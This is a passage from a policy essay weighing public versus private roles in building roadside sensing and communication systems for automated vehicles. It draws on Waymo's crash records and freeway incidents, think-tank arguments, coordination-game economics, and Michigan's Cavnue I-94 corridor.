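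|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse; 82% fewer with any injury |
| Waymo's journal paper | 56.7 million | 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians; 82% fewer for cyclists; 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions |
| Insurance Institute, 2021–24 | about 50 million | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to police |

The Institute's independent result is less favorable than Waymo's, but it covers a wider range of crashes, so the two don't conflict. In Austin, the Institute found that Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo did not open its Austin service to the public until 2025, so that sample was probably small. Waymo's cars also drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, a limit analysts raised in Quartz (2026).

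The record is too short to say much about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three over the same distance. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes and Waymo about 185.

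Roadside systems could have prevented at most those 185 crashes in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars drove, and some of them happened because another driver hit the Waymo. That is at most one injury crash avoided for every 1.5 million miles. The gain could still be worthwhile, especially if the fleet grows, but a sensing station would have to prevent many such crashes, or some very serious ones, to justify its cost.

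Other operators provide less evidence about American roads. Tesla, whose cars rely mainly on cameras, began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, using sensors on the truck, but within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. Baidu's Apollo Go has run driverless taxis in Wuhan since 2022. Its record is harder to interpret because China has installed roadside equipment in some cities and Baidu has promoted both that approach and vehicle-only driving.

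Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it develops its system "for the world as it is, including when infrastructure fails". Its cars still depend on things outside the vehicle, including maps that the company keeps up to date and remote staff who respond to a car's requests for guidance over a mobile network.

The evidence is also weakest for the kind of road an Interstate-style programme would equip. Waymo tested on California freeways for years but began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. It allowed them in five areas and had stopped them everywhere by mid-November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Driverless operation without roadside equipment is therefore proven for many city streets but still unsettled for motorways.

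### The case for smart cars on plain roads

Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur who worked on Google's early self-driving car project, made the best-known case against smart roads in a Forbes article that proposed "smart cars on stupid roads". He was responding to the Michigan corridor between Detroit and Ann Arbor. His model was the internet, a simple network where innovation happens in the connected devices.

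His second argument is about how fast equipment improves. In the passages The Autopian quotes, he says people replace their phones every year or two, whereas infrastructure takes so long to build that it is likely to be obsolete when it opens. Cars last about 20 years, much longer than phones, but a robotaxi would drive three to five times as many miles a year as an ordinary car and wear out sooner. Its makers would also design it so that mechanics could install newer parts, and it could drive itself to the depot for the work.

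The Autopian's writer found the comparison with phones careless, because people can restart a phone that crashes. He also doubted that upgrading thousands of cars is more efficient than upgrading one road that serves them all. Old networks can also adapt to new uses, as when telephone companies carried faxes and then broadband over copper lines they had installed for voice calls.

That last example supports Templeton's argument at least as much as it weakens it. The copper lines lasted because they were simple, and most of the new capability came from the equipment at either end. A roadside pole with power and a fibre-optic cable might last as the copper lines did, but the cameras and computer on it would become outdated, as modems did.

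A stronger version of the internet argument is that roadside sensing stations would not remove any equipment from the car. An automated car must be able to stop for a child on a street with no station, so its maker has to install sensors and a computer anyway. A station that repeats the same work only adds some redundancy. Engineers apply a similar rule to communication networks. If the devices at the ends have to perform a function themselves, building it into the network as well is worthwhile only when the performance gain justifies the expense.

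The argument fails when the car lacks information that more computing can't supply. A better processor can help the car recognise a half-hidden cyclist sooner, but it can't help the car detect one completely hidden behind a bus. So the comparison with the internet works well against moving the car's perception and planning to the roadside, but less well against sending the car a few facts it can't get any other way.

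The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to federal spending on smart roads. Anthony Foxx, the Secretary of Transportation, had proposed spending $4 billion on self-driving technology in the 2017 budget, and Cato said most of it would go to connected vehicles. It argued that private companies had already shown that their cars could work without such equipment. That claim was premature, because the public could not yet hail a driverless car, but it has since proved true on city streets.

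Cato also expected that states unable to fill their potholes would take far too long to install a new electronic network. It warned of lock-in as well, which remains one of the best reasons for caution. A car's owner can download new software overnight, but changing roadside hardware means sending someone to every cabinet.

Cato's privacy objection is less convincing. Cato warned that officials could use connected roads to monitor everyone's travel, or even switch off the cars of people who drove too much, and that cars like Google's allowed no such control. But Waymo owns its cars, sends them instructions and knows where every passenger got in and out. With vehicle-only driving, a company can still collect that information, though some people would prefer that to the government collecting it. Cato's worst case, in which federal rules let cars drive themselves only on connected roads, has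 not happened.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, took a more moderate position. In *Autonomous Now*, McGillis (2023) advised states to invest in good infrastructure that helps automated vehicles "without prematurely committing" to V2I, which leaves room to buy the equipment later if it proves useful. Although he opposed early V2I spending, he wanted the federal government to use its highway funding to push states into accepting automated trucks, a form of leverage that was one of the more effective parts of the Interstate model.

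### Work zones, emergencies, floods and hidden people

Waymo's cars have had the most trouble with temporary changes to the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, describes six occasions in April 2026 when its cars drove past signs for closed ramps in Phoenix and into planned freeway work zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

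Waymo stopped freeway service, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. The new software was better at recognising work zones and slowed cars that might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

Then, on 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the next day another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a police car slows everyone behind it, usually by weaving across the lanes. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California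 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

These incidents are the best recent evidence for telling cars about the road ahead. The Phoenix closures were planned and in known locations, but six cars drove in anyway. A roadside unit before the ramp or a message over the mobile network could have warned them. For the traffic break, a transmitter in the police car would have been more useful, because the hazard was moving.

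But missing information was only part of the problem. The recall report attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A message about the work zone can correct the first fault, but it may not change the behaviour of a car that detects the cones and drives between them to avoid something else. A message alone would also not satisfy California, which wants Waymo to prove that its own system can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles.

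Floods raise a similar problem. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). That fault was in the car's response to water it had already detected. But a car's sensors can't easily judge the water's depth from its surface, and a cheap gauge at a known low point could measure it. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had reduced its fleet because of the forecast, but The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled before the company suspended service. Gauges at those two places might have kept the cars away.

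The clearest case for roadside sensing remains detecting pedestrians and cyclists hidden from view, because neither a map nor a closure notice can reveal them. Waymo achieved its 92% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians without roadside sensing, which suggests that careful driving already prevents most of the harm. However, crash counts leave out near misses. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruption to emergency crews. A city could put sensing stations first at the junctions where close calls cluster.

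Human drivers might gain more from roadside systems than automated cars do. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have about five and a half times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. Waymo's fleet is also only about one in 70,000 of the more than 280 million vehicles registered in the United States. The 41% drop in red-light violations in New York came from warning people, but most human-driven cars have no radio to receive such a warning. Advocates who rely on this benefit are arguing for a road safety programme, and it should compete for money with speed cameras and safer junctions, which work on cars of any age.

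### The San Francisco power cut

The hardest case for both sides is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

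Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm its choice before moving. Waymo had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

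A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen:

*growth of the queue = requests per hour − answers per hour*

Suppose the staff can answer 200 requests an hour and the power cut produces 300 an hour. After half an hour, 50 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 15 minutes. Each stopped car also delays the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymos. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the company might have had to free particular cars first. This would be hard for an operator that handles each car separately.

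Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all wait for help from the same small group of people. Robotaxis in a fleet share software and support staff, so one unusual event can stop many of them at once. The fleet could therefore make 7,000 successful crossings and still cause gridlock, even though each car operated cautiously.

As the power cut went on, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo suspended its service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating its software to alert every car to regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also revised its confirmation checks and emergency plans.

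Roadside equipment would probably have helped little, and some of it would have failed too. A roadside unit that broadcasts signal timing usually sits at the junction and shares the signal's power supply, so without a backup battery it would have stopped broadcasting when the light went dark. A unit with a battery could have reported that the signal was out, but the cars could already detect that.

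Backup power would be better used for the traffic signal itself, since a working light helps everyone at the junction, including pedestrians. Sensing stations would need much larger batteries than radios would. A station that draws 800 watts would need an 8 kilowatt-hour battery to run for ten hours, and the city would need one at every station. If only some stations failed, cars would have to cope with coverage that changed from street to street.

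The whole district had lost power, so there was no point in treating each dark signal as a separate problem, but the cars lacked this information. The electricity company had it, and Waymo could send it to the cars over its existing connection. Mobile networks can also fail in a long power cut, but Waymo blamed a lack of timely answers, not lost connections.

V2V radios might have helped somewhat because they run on the car's own battery, so two equipped cars could agree on who goes first even during a power outage. They would still have to take turns with human drivers and obey the police officers directing traffic by hand at some junctions.

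The power cut most weakens the case for designs that move perception or planning to roadside stations. Cars that depended on those stations would have had to stop across a third of the city, and a remote employee could not have replaced their missing sensors, however quickly they replied. The power cut also supports sharing information between cities, utilities and fleet operators, which was still needed after Waymo's software update. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after fireworks in the city's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The city knew the date of the fireworks, so an agreed limit on robotaxis in the area might have prevented much of the trouble.

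### Markings, pavement and closure data

Both think tanks would prefer that governments maintain ordinary roads. Cato wanted them to keep "the potholes filled, the stripes painted" and otherwise stay out of the way. Clear lane markings help a car's cameras find the edge of the lane, and on sound pavement the car doesn't have to hit a pothole or move into the next lane to avoid it. Human drivers get the same benefits immediately. Like the original Interstates, freshly painted lines work for any vehicle, even if the next town uses a different supplier.

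Better road maintenance would not have stopped the cars in Phoenix, which drove past signs that were already there. Accurate public data on closures might have helped. This is a middle option between a plain road and a smart one, since no one has to install a radio or a sensor at the roadside. A road crew records which lanes it will close, where and for how long. The state publishes the record in a standard form, and fleet operators and navigation apps use it to route their vehicles around the closure. The federal Connected Corridors programme chose shared data on lane closures as its first task, which looks sensible given Waymo's experience that year.

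Lane-closure data is difficult to keep accurate. If a crew closes the left lane instead of the right, or finishes three hours late, a record that was correct in the morning becomes wrong by the afternoon. A car will take an unnecessary detour if the record wrongly shows a lane as closed, but it may drive towards people at work if the record wrongly shows a lane as open. Operators should therefore use closure notices to make cars more cautious, but never treat the absence of a notice as proof that a lane is clear.

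A state could reduce the errors by fitting location transmitters to the cones or illuminated arrow boards that crews already put out. The record would then show the actual closure instead of the planned one. The transmitters are small roadside electronics, but crews take them away when the job ends, and the state can replace them without digging up the road.

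## Who would build the systems if government did not

A state can publish its lane closures without waiting for anyone else. Radios and sensing stations are harder to start, because they depend on carmakers fitting matching equipment. The two standard economic arguments for government action in such cases are that the service is a public good and that the parties have failed to coordinate.

### How far a roadside message is a public good

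One person's use of a public good leaves just as much for everyone else, and the supplier cannot keep anyone from using it. Companies tend to supply too little of such a good because people can use it without paying.

A broadcast warning about a crash is non-rival, since it costs the same to reach one car or a thousand. More ambitious systems are less so, because a roadside computer that plans every vehicle's path has more work to do with each extra vehicle. Most roadside messages are excludable, because an operator can encrypt them and sell subscriptions, as satellite television companies do.

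Lights set into the road come closer to a pure public good, because any driver or camera can use them and nobody could charge for looking at them. *Smart Cities, Dumb Infrastructure* (Ray and Skorup 2019), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, puts the price of solar-powered lane markers at $50 each, or $1,760 a mile with one every 50 yards. A single line of them along all 49,000 miles of Interstate would cost about $86 million.

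A company could charge drivers for hazard warnings, but this would be wasteful. Suppose 10,000 drivers on a corridor would each pay $20 a year for the warnings and another 10,000 would pay $4, so that the warnings are worth $240,000 a year to drivers. If the service costs $150,000 a year, a company can charge $20, collect $200,000 and make a profit, but half the drivers go without warnings that would cost nothing extra to send. If the service costs $220,000, no single price covers it, because charging $20 raises $200,000 and charging $4 raises only $80,000. No company would then build it, even though it is worth more than it costs. Warnings also protect people who would never subscribe, such as pedestrians.

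The gain from sharing grows with the number of firms that share. Rao (2025), in *Public Infrastructure Investments for Space Market Development*, derives a rule for space agencies that would apply equally to roads. A public dollar spent on shared infrastructure helps competing firms more than a dollar paid to them directly if:

*saving to each firm per dollar of shared infrastructure > 1 ÷ number of firms*

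With four robotaxi companies, each dollar spent on roadside equipment would have to save each company more than 25 cents to be worthwhile. Rao assumes that firms value shared infrastructure at its full cost, which is plausible for the life support that every crewed space station needs. But a robotaxi company whose cars already carry lidar might save almost nothing from roadside equipment. Rao's other example, the US Space Force's free catalogue of more than 49,000 objects in orbit, is closer to a public record of lane closures. Every operator needs the same facts, and private firms can build their own services from them.

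### Carmakers and road authorities

An example with invented numbers shows the coordination failure. Suppose it costs carmakers $2 billion to fit radios and road authorities $2 billion to install roadside units. Each side gets $5 billion of benefits if both invest, but a side that invests alone gets none. The table gives the net result in billions of dollars, with carmakers first.

| | Road authorities install units | Road authorities do not |
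|---|---|---|
| **Carmakers fit radios** | +3, +3 | −2, 0 |
| **Carmakers do not** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Neither side gains by investing first, but once both have invested, neither gains by pulling out. Both situations are stable, so the country could stay in the worse one, with no investment, for decades. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part, but may each settle for a hare instead.

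Carmakers do not need certainty before they invest. They break even when:

*chance that the roads get equipment = cost ÷ benefit if both invest = 2 ÷ 5 = 40%*

A government could therefore solve the problem just by raising carmakers' confidence above 40%, perhaps with a firm timetable and a budget. The table does not show that the federal government would need to pay 90% of the cost, as it did for the Interstates.

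The required confidence rises as vehicles get better at driving alone, because the roadside equipment adds less. If the benefit to carmakers falls from $5 billion to $2.5 billion, they need to be 80% sure. If it falls below $2 billion, they should not invest even if every road has a unit, and the lack of investment is no longer a failure. Ray and Skorup cite a 2019 talk in which Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, said that the company's cars made all their driving decisions on board but could use faster networks for "expanded capability". That suggests the equipment has some benefit, though perhaps a small one.

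The actual problem is also harder than the one in the table, which has only two players. The United States has dozens of carmakers and thousands of road authorities, and a carmaker that sells the same model everywhere is unlikely to change its design for one state.

### Why early benefits are small

New York's pilot produced few V2V encounters because both vehicles needed a radio, and the same problem would hold back a national programme. If vehicles meet at random:

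*share of traffic a roadside unit reaches = equipped share*

*share of vehicle pairs that can communicate = equipped share × equipped share*

| Vehicles with a radio | Passing traffic a roadside unit reaches | Vehicle pairs that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

A driver might be offered a V2V radio for $300 that would be worth $1,000 over the life of the car if every other vehicle had one. When only 10% of vehicles have one, it is worth $100, so the driver should wait until the share reaches 30%. If every driver waits, the share will never get there. Drivers also ignore the benefit to others when deciding whether to buy. At a 20% share, the radio is worth $200 to its buyer and another $200 to the people who already have one, so the purchase would be worthwhile for drivers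 as a group, but the buyer would still refuse.

Roadside units have a milder version of the same problem. If 10% of vehicles and 20% of junctions have equipment, a message can get through on only 2% of trips across a junction. A city can raise that share by equipping its busiest junctions first. It can also start with buses on one route or trucks on one freight corridor, which meet each other far more often than they would if they were spread randomly through national traffic.

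### Build, require, contract out or wait

A government could work on either side of the table, hand the job to a company, or leave the matter alone.

| Remedy | What it would fix | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public construction | Gives carmakers a network to design for | Equipment fails or ages before many cars can use it |
| Mandate on vehicles | Raises the equipped share without relying on buyers | Every buyer pays for what may be the wrong technology |
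| Private concession | Brings in private money and puts it at risk | A company controls part of a public road and serves those who pay |
| Waiting | Avoids equipment that better cars would make unnecessary | Preventable crashes continue, and nobody learns what works |

The initial cost of public construction looks affordable. Ray and Skorup cite an official estimate of $50,000 to equip a junction, not counting upkeep. The United States had about 330,000 traffic lights in 2007. At that price, equipping all of them would cost roughly $16.5 billion, and equipping the 20% that state highway officials hoped to reach by 2025 would cost $3.3 billion.

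Upkeep is the weak point. In an early federal test around Detroit, about half of the 58 roadside units failed within a year, usually because water got in. Randal O'Toole of the Cato Institute, quoted by Bailey of Reason magazine, saw the state of ordinary traffic signals as a warning. The Department of Transportation estimated that 75% of the country's signals in 2007 had bad timing or obsolete controls. That figure is old and could equally support spending more on signals, but it suggests that a national programme should not rely on good local maintenance.

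The case for waiting is that a city can learn more before it spends. In *Cities Should Not Build for Autonomous Vehicles*, Skorup and Hamilton expected the market to move so fast that municipal investments would be out of date. (They had also written the opposite case, *Resolved*, which pointed to uses such as remote-controlled trucks and beacons for deliveries.) Suppose a city could spend $10 million on a system that is equally likely to be worth $16 million or $2 million. Building now loses $1 million on average. If the city waits two years, learns the system's value and builds only if it is high, it gains $2 million on average, even if the delay reduces the higher value by $2 million.

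This calculation assumes that the city learns something while it waits, but it will learn only if someone else builds a system. If every city waits, none of them learns anything. Trial results are close to a public good because any city can read them for free, so even someone who favours waiting has a reason to want federal money for trials.

### The V2V mandate that never took effect

In January 2017 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring V2V radios in most new vehicles. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had reserved a band for road safety in 1999, but the first American car with a suitable radio came out only in 2016. Ray and Skorup explain that officials expected a mandate to give states and cities a reason to install roadside units, once most cars could use them.

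A mandate to put a radio in every new vehicle would have raised the share of vehicles equipped only gradually. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year and own about 280 million. The equipped share would reach about 6% after one year, 29% after five and 57% after ten, if none of the equipped vehicles left the road. The share of vehicle pairs able to communicate with each other would be 0.3%, 8% and 33% after the same periods. New cars travel more miles than old ones, so the figures in traffic would be somewhat higher. Still, a politician who voted for the mandate could have pointed to few benefits by the next election.

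The Trump administration shelved the proposal that autumn by listing it as a long-term action, which meant no progress was expected for at least a year. The department then said it did not want to favour any one technology. It formally withdrew the proposal in 2023, after the FCC decided to phase out the radio standard it relied on.

Because the rule never took effect, we cannot know from its history whether a mandate would have ended the coordination failure. The history does show that a proposed rule is a weak commitment. A carmaker that fitted radios in 2016 because it expected the mandate would have paid for equipment that could communicate with hardly any other car, which is the worst outcome in the table.

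There were also technical reasons for caution. Research for the department, published months before the proposal, found that the permitted errors were too large for the radios to deliver the intended safety benefits reliably. Still, the FCC might have kept the standard if millions of cars had been using it. The mandate would then have given carmakers the stability they lacked but kept the country on an older radio.

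The department's next plan, in August 2024, set targets but required nothing of carmakers. Ionescu (2024) reports in *Federal Plan Outlines Deployment of 'Vehicle-to-Everything' Tech* that the plan aimed for V2X at traffic lights in a quarter of the largest metropolitan areas and on 20% of the National Highway System by 2028, four years earlier than the date American Infrastructure reported.

### Cavnue's lane on Interstate 94

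Michigan's project with Cavnue, the main American test of a private concession, has changed a great deal since Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced it in August 2020. *‘Road of the future’ to link Detroit and Ann Arbor* (Roberts, 2020) described new roads beside the existing ones, open only to driverless vehicles. Governments would charge companies for access and could use the money to subsidise public transport. Cavnue belonged to an infrastructure company backed by Alphabet and a Canadian pension fund, and its advisers came from Ford, GM, Waymo, Toyota and others.

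Jonathan Winer, one of Cavnue's founders, told Roberts that driverless cars in cities had proved "harder than we thought" and that the industry needed a simpler place to make money. That was a reasonable judgement in 2020, but Waymo has since succeeded in cities and struggled on freeways. This makes it less likely that automated vehicles need to start on freeways, but if anything it strengthens the case for helping them there.

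The plan for new roads soon became a plan to use a lane of an existing one. Michigan Department of Transportation's *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle Corridor Project* explains that the state considered adding a lane but lacked the land. It now plans to convert the left lane in each direction along about 39 miles, probably separating it with flexible posts. At first, all vehicles except heavy trucks could use the lane. The state might reserve it for automated and connected vehicles once enough of them were using it.

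Under a preliminary agreement that Cavnue (2024) announced in December, the corridor would be "fully funded, executed, and operated by Cavnue". The company would also keep the hardware and software up to date, so it would bear the risk of obsolescence that worries critics of public construction. The state says it has contributed only staff time. Cavnue paid for the design, permits and construction of the three-mile pilot, according to Michigan Public (2024).

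Michigan's main contribution is the lane, which drivers and taxpayers have already paid for and which runs through land that nobody could cheaply assemble again. State senator Jeff Irwin told Current, an Ann Arbor magazine, that highways are "multibillion-dollar resources" and that he wanted to know how the public would benefit from "cordoning it off". Michigan also provided the legal powers through a 2021 bill that lets its transportation department designate roads for automated vehicles, contract with companies to run them and allow a user fee.

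Relying on a fee brings back the coordination failure. The Autopian reported that the project had raised $130 million. A 6% annual return on that sum would be $7.8 million, which would require about 10,700 paid trips a day at $2 each, before any running costs. The lane earns no tolls while it is free for everyone, so Cavnue would have to fund the early years and hope that enough equipped cars arrived later.

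Charging tolls would also need federal approval. Ray and Skorup explain that federal law generally allows new toll lanes on an Interstate only if the number of free lanes does not fall. A toll on a converted lane would break that rule unless Michigan qualified for an exemption.

Local politicians have objected to the proposed tolls. Yousef Rabhi, a commissioner in Washtenaw County, complained to WEMU (2024) that the company would be "profiting off of this piece of public infrastructure". In May 2025 the county board voted unanimously against the corridor and against toll lanes in general. In its resolution, quoted in Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*, the board warned that fees could fall hardest on "low-income and marginalized communities". The county cannot veto the project, but a governor would have to defend the only toll road in Michigan.

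The project had cleared its environmental review a month earlier, on 25 April 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration. But Cavnue has built only the pilot, and its project page still describes the 39-mile corridor as a future project. The engineering firm Consor bought Cavnue in February 2026 for an undisclosed price, according to MergerLinks' *New Mountain-backed Consor completed the acquisition of Cavnue* (2026).

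Cavnue has meanwhile found other customers. In March, the Tennessee Department of Transportation (2026) chose it for a freight pilot on Interstate 40. In April, Cavnue (2026) announced a contract to supply Virginia with live traffic data for each lane of Interstate 95 around Richmond. Virginia is buying the data for its own traffic managers, so the arrangement doesn't need a reserved lane, a toll or special equipment in cars. This is consistent with the Wyoming pilot, where the road agency benefited more clearly than drivers did. If a state will pay for the data, a private firm can probably build roadside sensing without solving the coordination failure, but the money is still public.

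### The trouble with dedicated lanes

A reserved lane makes automated driving easier because it removes many of the situations that confuse the software. The Autopian expected this to bring full automation much sooner, and thought the lane could also deal with a car that breaks down when its human driver does not respond.

How much a reserved lane crowds other traffic depends on how many vehicles qualify to use it. The pilot section has three lanes in its direction. If 10% of vehicles can use the reserved lane, the other 90% must fit into two, so each ordinary lane carries 45% of the traffic instead of 33%, an increase of 35%. The ordinary lanes remain more crowded than before until a third of vehicles qualify, or longer if some of those vehicles stay in the ordinary lanes. Automated vehicles that can safely follow each other more closely would carry more people in the same space, but only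 once there are enough of them to fill the lane.

Vehicles can enter and leave the lane only at gaps in the posts, and a vehicle that depends on the lane needs a driver to finish its journey. Michigan's plan avoids the worst of these problems by letting everyone in at the start and allowing buses to use the lane for free, but it loses most of the simplicity a dedicated lane was supposed to provide because automated cars still share the lane with human drivers.

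Unlike Cavnue, a government that wanted such lanes could leave them open for as long as ordinary drivers needed them, because it would not have to earn a return from tolls. But the lanes would take up just as much space, and giving a third of a busy road to a tenth of its users would be no fairer under public ownership.

### Competition on public poles

Ray and Skorup want government to own or regulate the plain parts of the network and leave the clever parts to the market. They worry that a company with a concession would control the poles beside the road and use that control to shut out rivals who wanted to offer mobile coverage or traffic data. They divide the system into three layers:

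- Basic infrastructure is the land, poles, cabinets and electricity supply. It lasts for decades, and government should direct most of its money and regulation here.
- Network infrastructure is the fibre-optic cable and data networks. They think the right mix of public and private depends on the case.
- Devices are the radios and other equipment that people or companies replace often. They would leave these to competing suppliers.

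The argument draws on telephone regulation. In the 1970s the FCC made AT&T, which had a near-monopoly, let customers plug other companies' equipment into its network. The rule worked because the connection was simple and regulators could easily check it. Later attempts to make telephone companies share the inside of their networks mostly failed, because an owner could obstruct a rival in many small ways that regulators couldn't monitor. A foot of space on a utility pole is more like the telephone socket, since it is also simple and easy to check. American law has regulated access to poles since 1978.

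In Michigan, their approach would let Cavnue keep an exclusive right to collect any toll while other firms attached equipment to the same poles. This is a good way to address lock-in, because a competitor could install better sensors without digging up the median if Cavnue's became outdated.

The proposal is weaker on wireless standards. Ray and Skorup argue that government should avoid prescribing them for V2I, just as it avoids prescribing them for mobile phones. But a car that drives from Ohio to Michigan has to understand the messages in both states, or its maker will have little reason to fit a receiver. Their own examples of success depended on government specifying how equipment connects. The FCC specified how a telephone plugs in, and federal rules fix the width of a petrol nozzle at 0.84 inches. An advocate of government leadership could accept nearly everything they propose and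 add one narrow rule requiring a common format for safety messages.

They also expected commercial services such as 5G to pay for much of the network. Cities own about 25 million streetlights, and phone companies want to put transmitters on many of them. These companies will invest where they have subscribers, so they could equip a city centre and leave a two-lane highway in Montana with nothing. In the 1930s, the Rural Electrification Administration dealt with a similar gap by lending to local cooperatives. Government could do the same, or pay only for the stretches that no company will cover.

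### Charging for roads

Winston and Karpilow (2020), in the Brookings Institution book *Autonomous Vehicles: The Road to Economic Growth?*, argue that bad policy threatens automated vehicles more than bad technology does. Governments rarely charge drivers for the congestion and road damage they cause, and without prices to guide them, they invest in the wrong places. Winston and Karpilow estimate that automated vehicles could add at least one percentage point to annual economic growth by reducing congestion, though they call the estimate rough. It is very ambitious, since it would match the growth Fernald credited to the road-building boom of the 1950s and 1960s.

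A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind. If one extra car delays each of 1,000 others by half a second, they lose a little over eight minutes in total, worth about $2.80 at $20 an hour. The driver has no reason to consider this delay unless somebody charges for it. Automated vehicles make charging more important, because an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to mind the delay. With trucks, the main problem is road wear. Ray and Skorup cite the engineers' rule that damage rises with the fourth power of the weight on an axle, so doubling the weight does 16 times the damage.

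Prices would also help determine who builds roadside systems. If drivers were willing to pay more for a lane where sensors kept traffic flowing, the road's owner would know the sensors were worth having and could use the revenue to pay for them. Otherwise, the owner could stop buying them. The Interstate programme's flat fuel tax did not show whether drivers valued a particular improvement enough to pay for it.

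Winston and Karpilow think government leadership is still necessary with pricing. They want public authorities to install and manage some of the communication equipment, and only government can set a charge on a public road. Pricing also does not solve the stag hunt, because nobody will pay for messages that their car cannot receive, and it would not account for the safety benefit to pedestrians. Washtenaw County's objection about poorer drivers applies to any road charge, although a government could return some of the revenue to them or spend it on buses.

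### Handing highways back to the states

American Affairs' *Transportation Policy in the Age of Disruption* (spring 2026) proposes shrinking the federal role to maintaining the Interstates and federally owned roads and running the existing safety and data programmes. States would decide everything else. The article accepts that a national programme made sense when every state wanted an Interstate. Today Southern cities are growing and need new roads, while more motorways around Cleveland or Buffalo would mainly move people from one suburb to another. Some states want more public transport, and others want more lanes. States could raise their own money from tolls or from mileage fees such as Oregon's 2.3 cents a mile.

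Devolution would let states try different approaches to automated vehicles. One could buy traffic data as Virginia does, another could open its poles to competitors, and a third could do no more than paint its lane lines. If one state chose badly, the other 49 would not be bound by its choice. The article warns states against companies that lobby to have their technical approach written into law, but those companies could lobby Congress too.

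It adds that planners should discount future benefits more heavily because automated vehicles make long forecasts unreliable. Heavier discounting weakens the case for new lanes more than the case for electronics. A benefit of $1 million a year for 30 years is worth $19.6 million today at a discount rate of 3% but only $12.4 million at 7%, a fall of 37%. For equipment that lasts four years, the fall is only 9%.

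The best argument against devolution is that it adds players to the stag hunt. A carmaker would have to guess what 50 states will do, and each state would know that its own decision hardly affects the carmaker's. States also have little reason to spend money on outsiders. In Indiana, more than half of heavy truck traffic starts and ends in other states, so most of the benefit from equipping its motorways for trucks would go to companies elsewhere. A state can recover the cost through truck tolls, but it may be tempted to charge outsiders more than locals. Rhode Island's truck tolls included a cap that favoured local trucks, and federal courts found the cap unconstitutional.

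These objections are a stronger case for federal standards than for federal construction. The article's proposal would keep federal safety programmes, so Washington could still set a message format or require radios in new cars while the states decided what equipment to install beside their roads.

### Poor and rural areas

The strongest argument for public money is that no other source would cover quiet roads. At the German price of about €200,000 for a motorway station over 15 years, and with four stations per kilometre, full coverage costs about €53,000 per kilometre a year. The charge needed to pay for it depends on traffic:

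*charge per vehicle-kilometre = yearly cost per kilometre ÷ vehicles per year*

The cost per vehicle-kilometre is about 0.3 cents on a motorway with 50,000 vehicles a day. On a rural road with 500 vehicles a day, it is 29 cents, or €29 for a 100-kilometre trip, and ten times as much if only a tenth of the vehicles can use the service. No concession could collect that much, but a national fund could cover the cost, as the Highway Trust Fund did for quiet stretches of Interstate.

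Whether remote roads should get these systems is less clear. A ranch road in Nevada was worth connecting in 1956 because trucks could not cross the gap without it, but a properly designed automated truck that loses its roadside messages can keep driving on its own sensors. Radios for weather and crash warnings are a more sensible purchase for such places. At $7,000 to $15,000 each, the 76 units along 402 miles of Interstate 80 in Wyoming would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.1 million to deploy.

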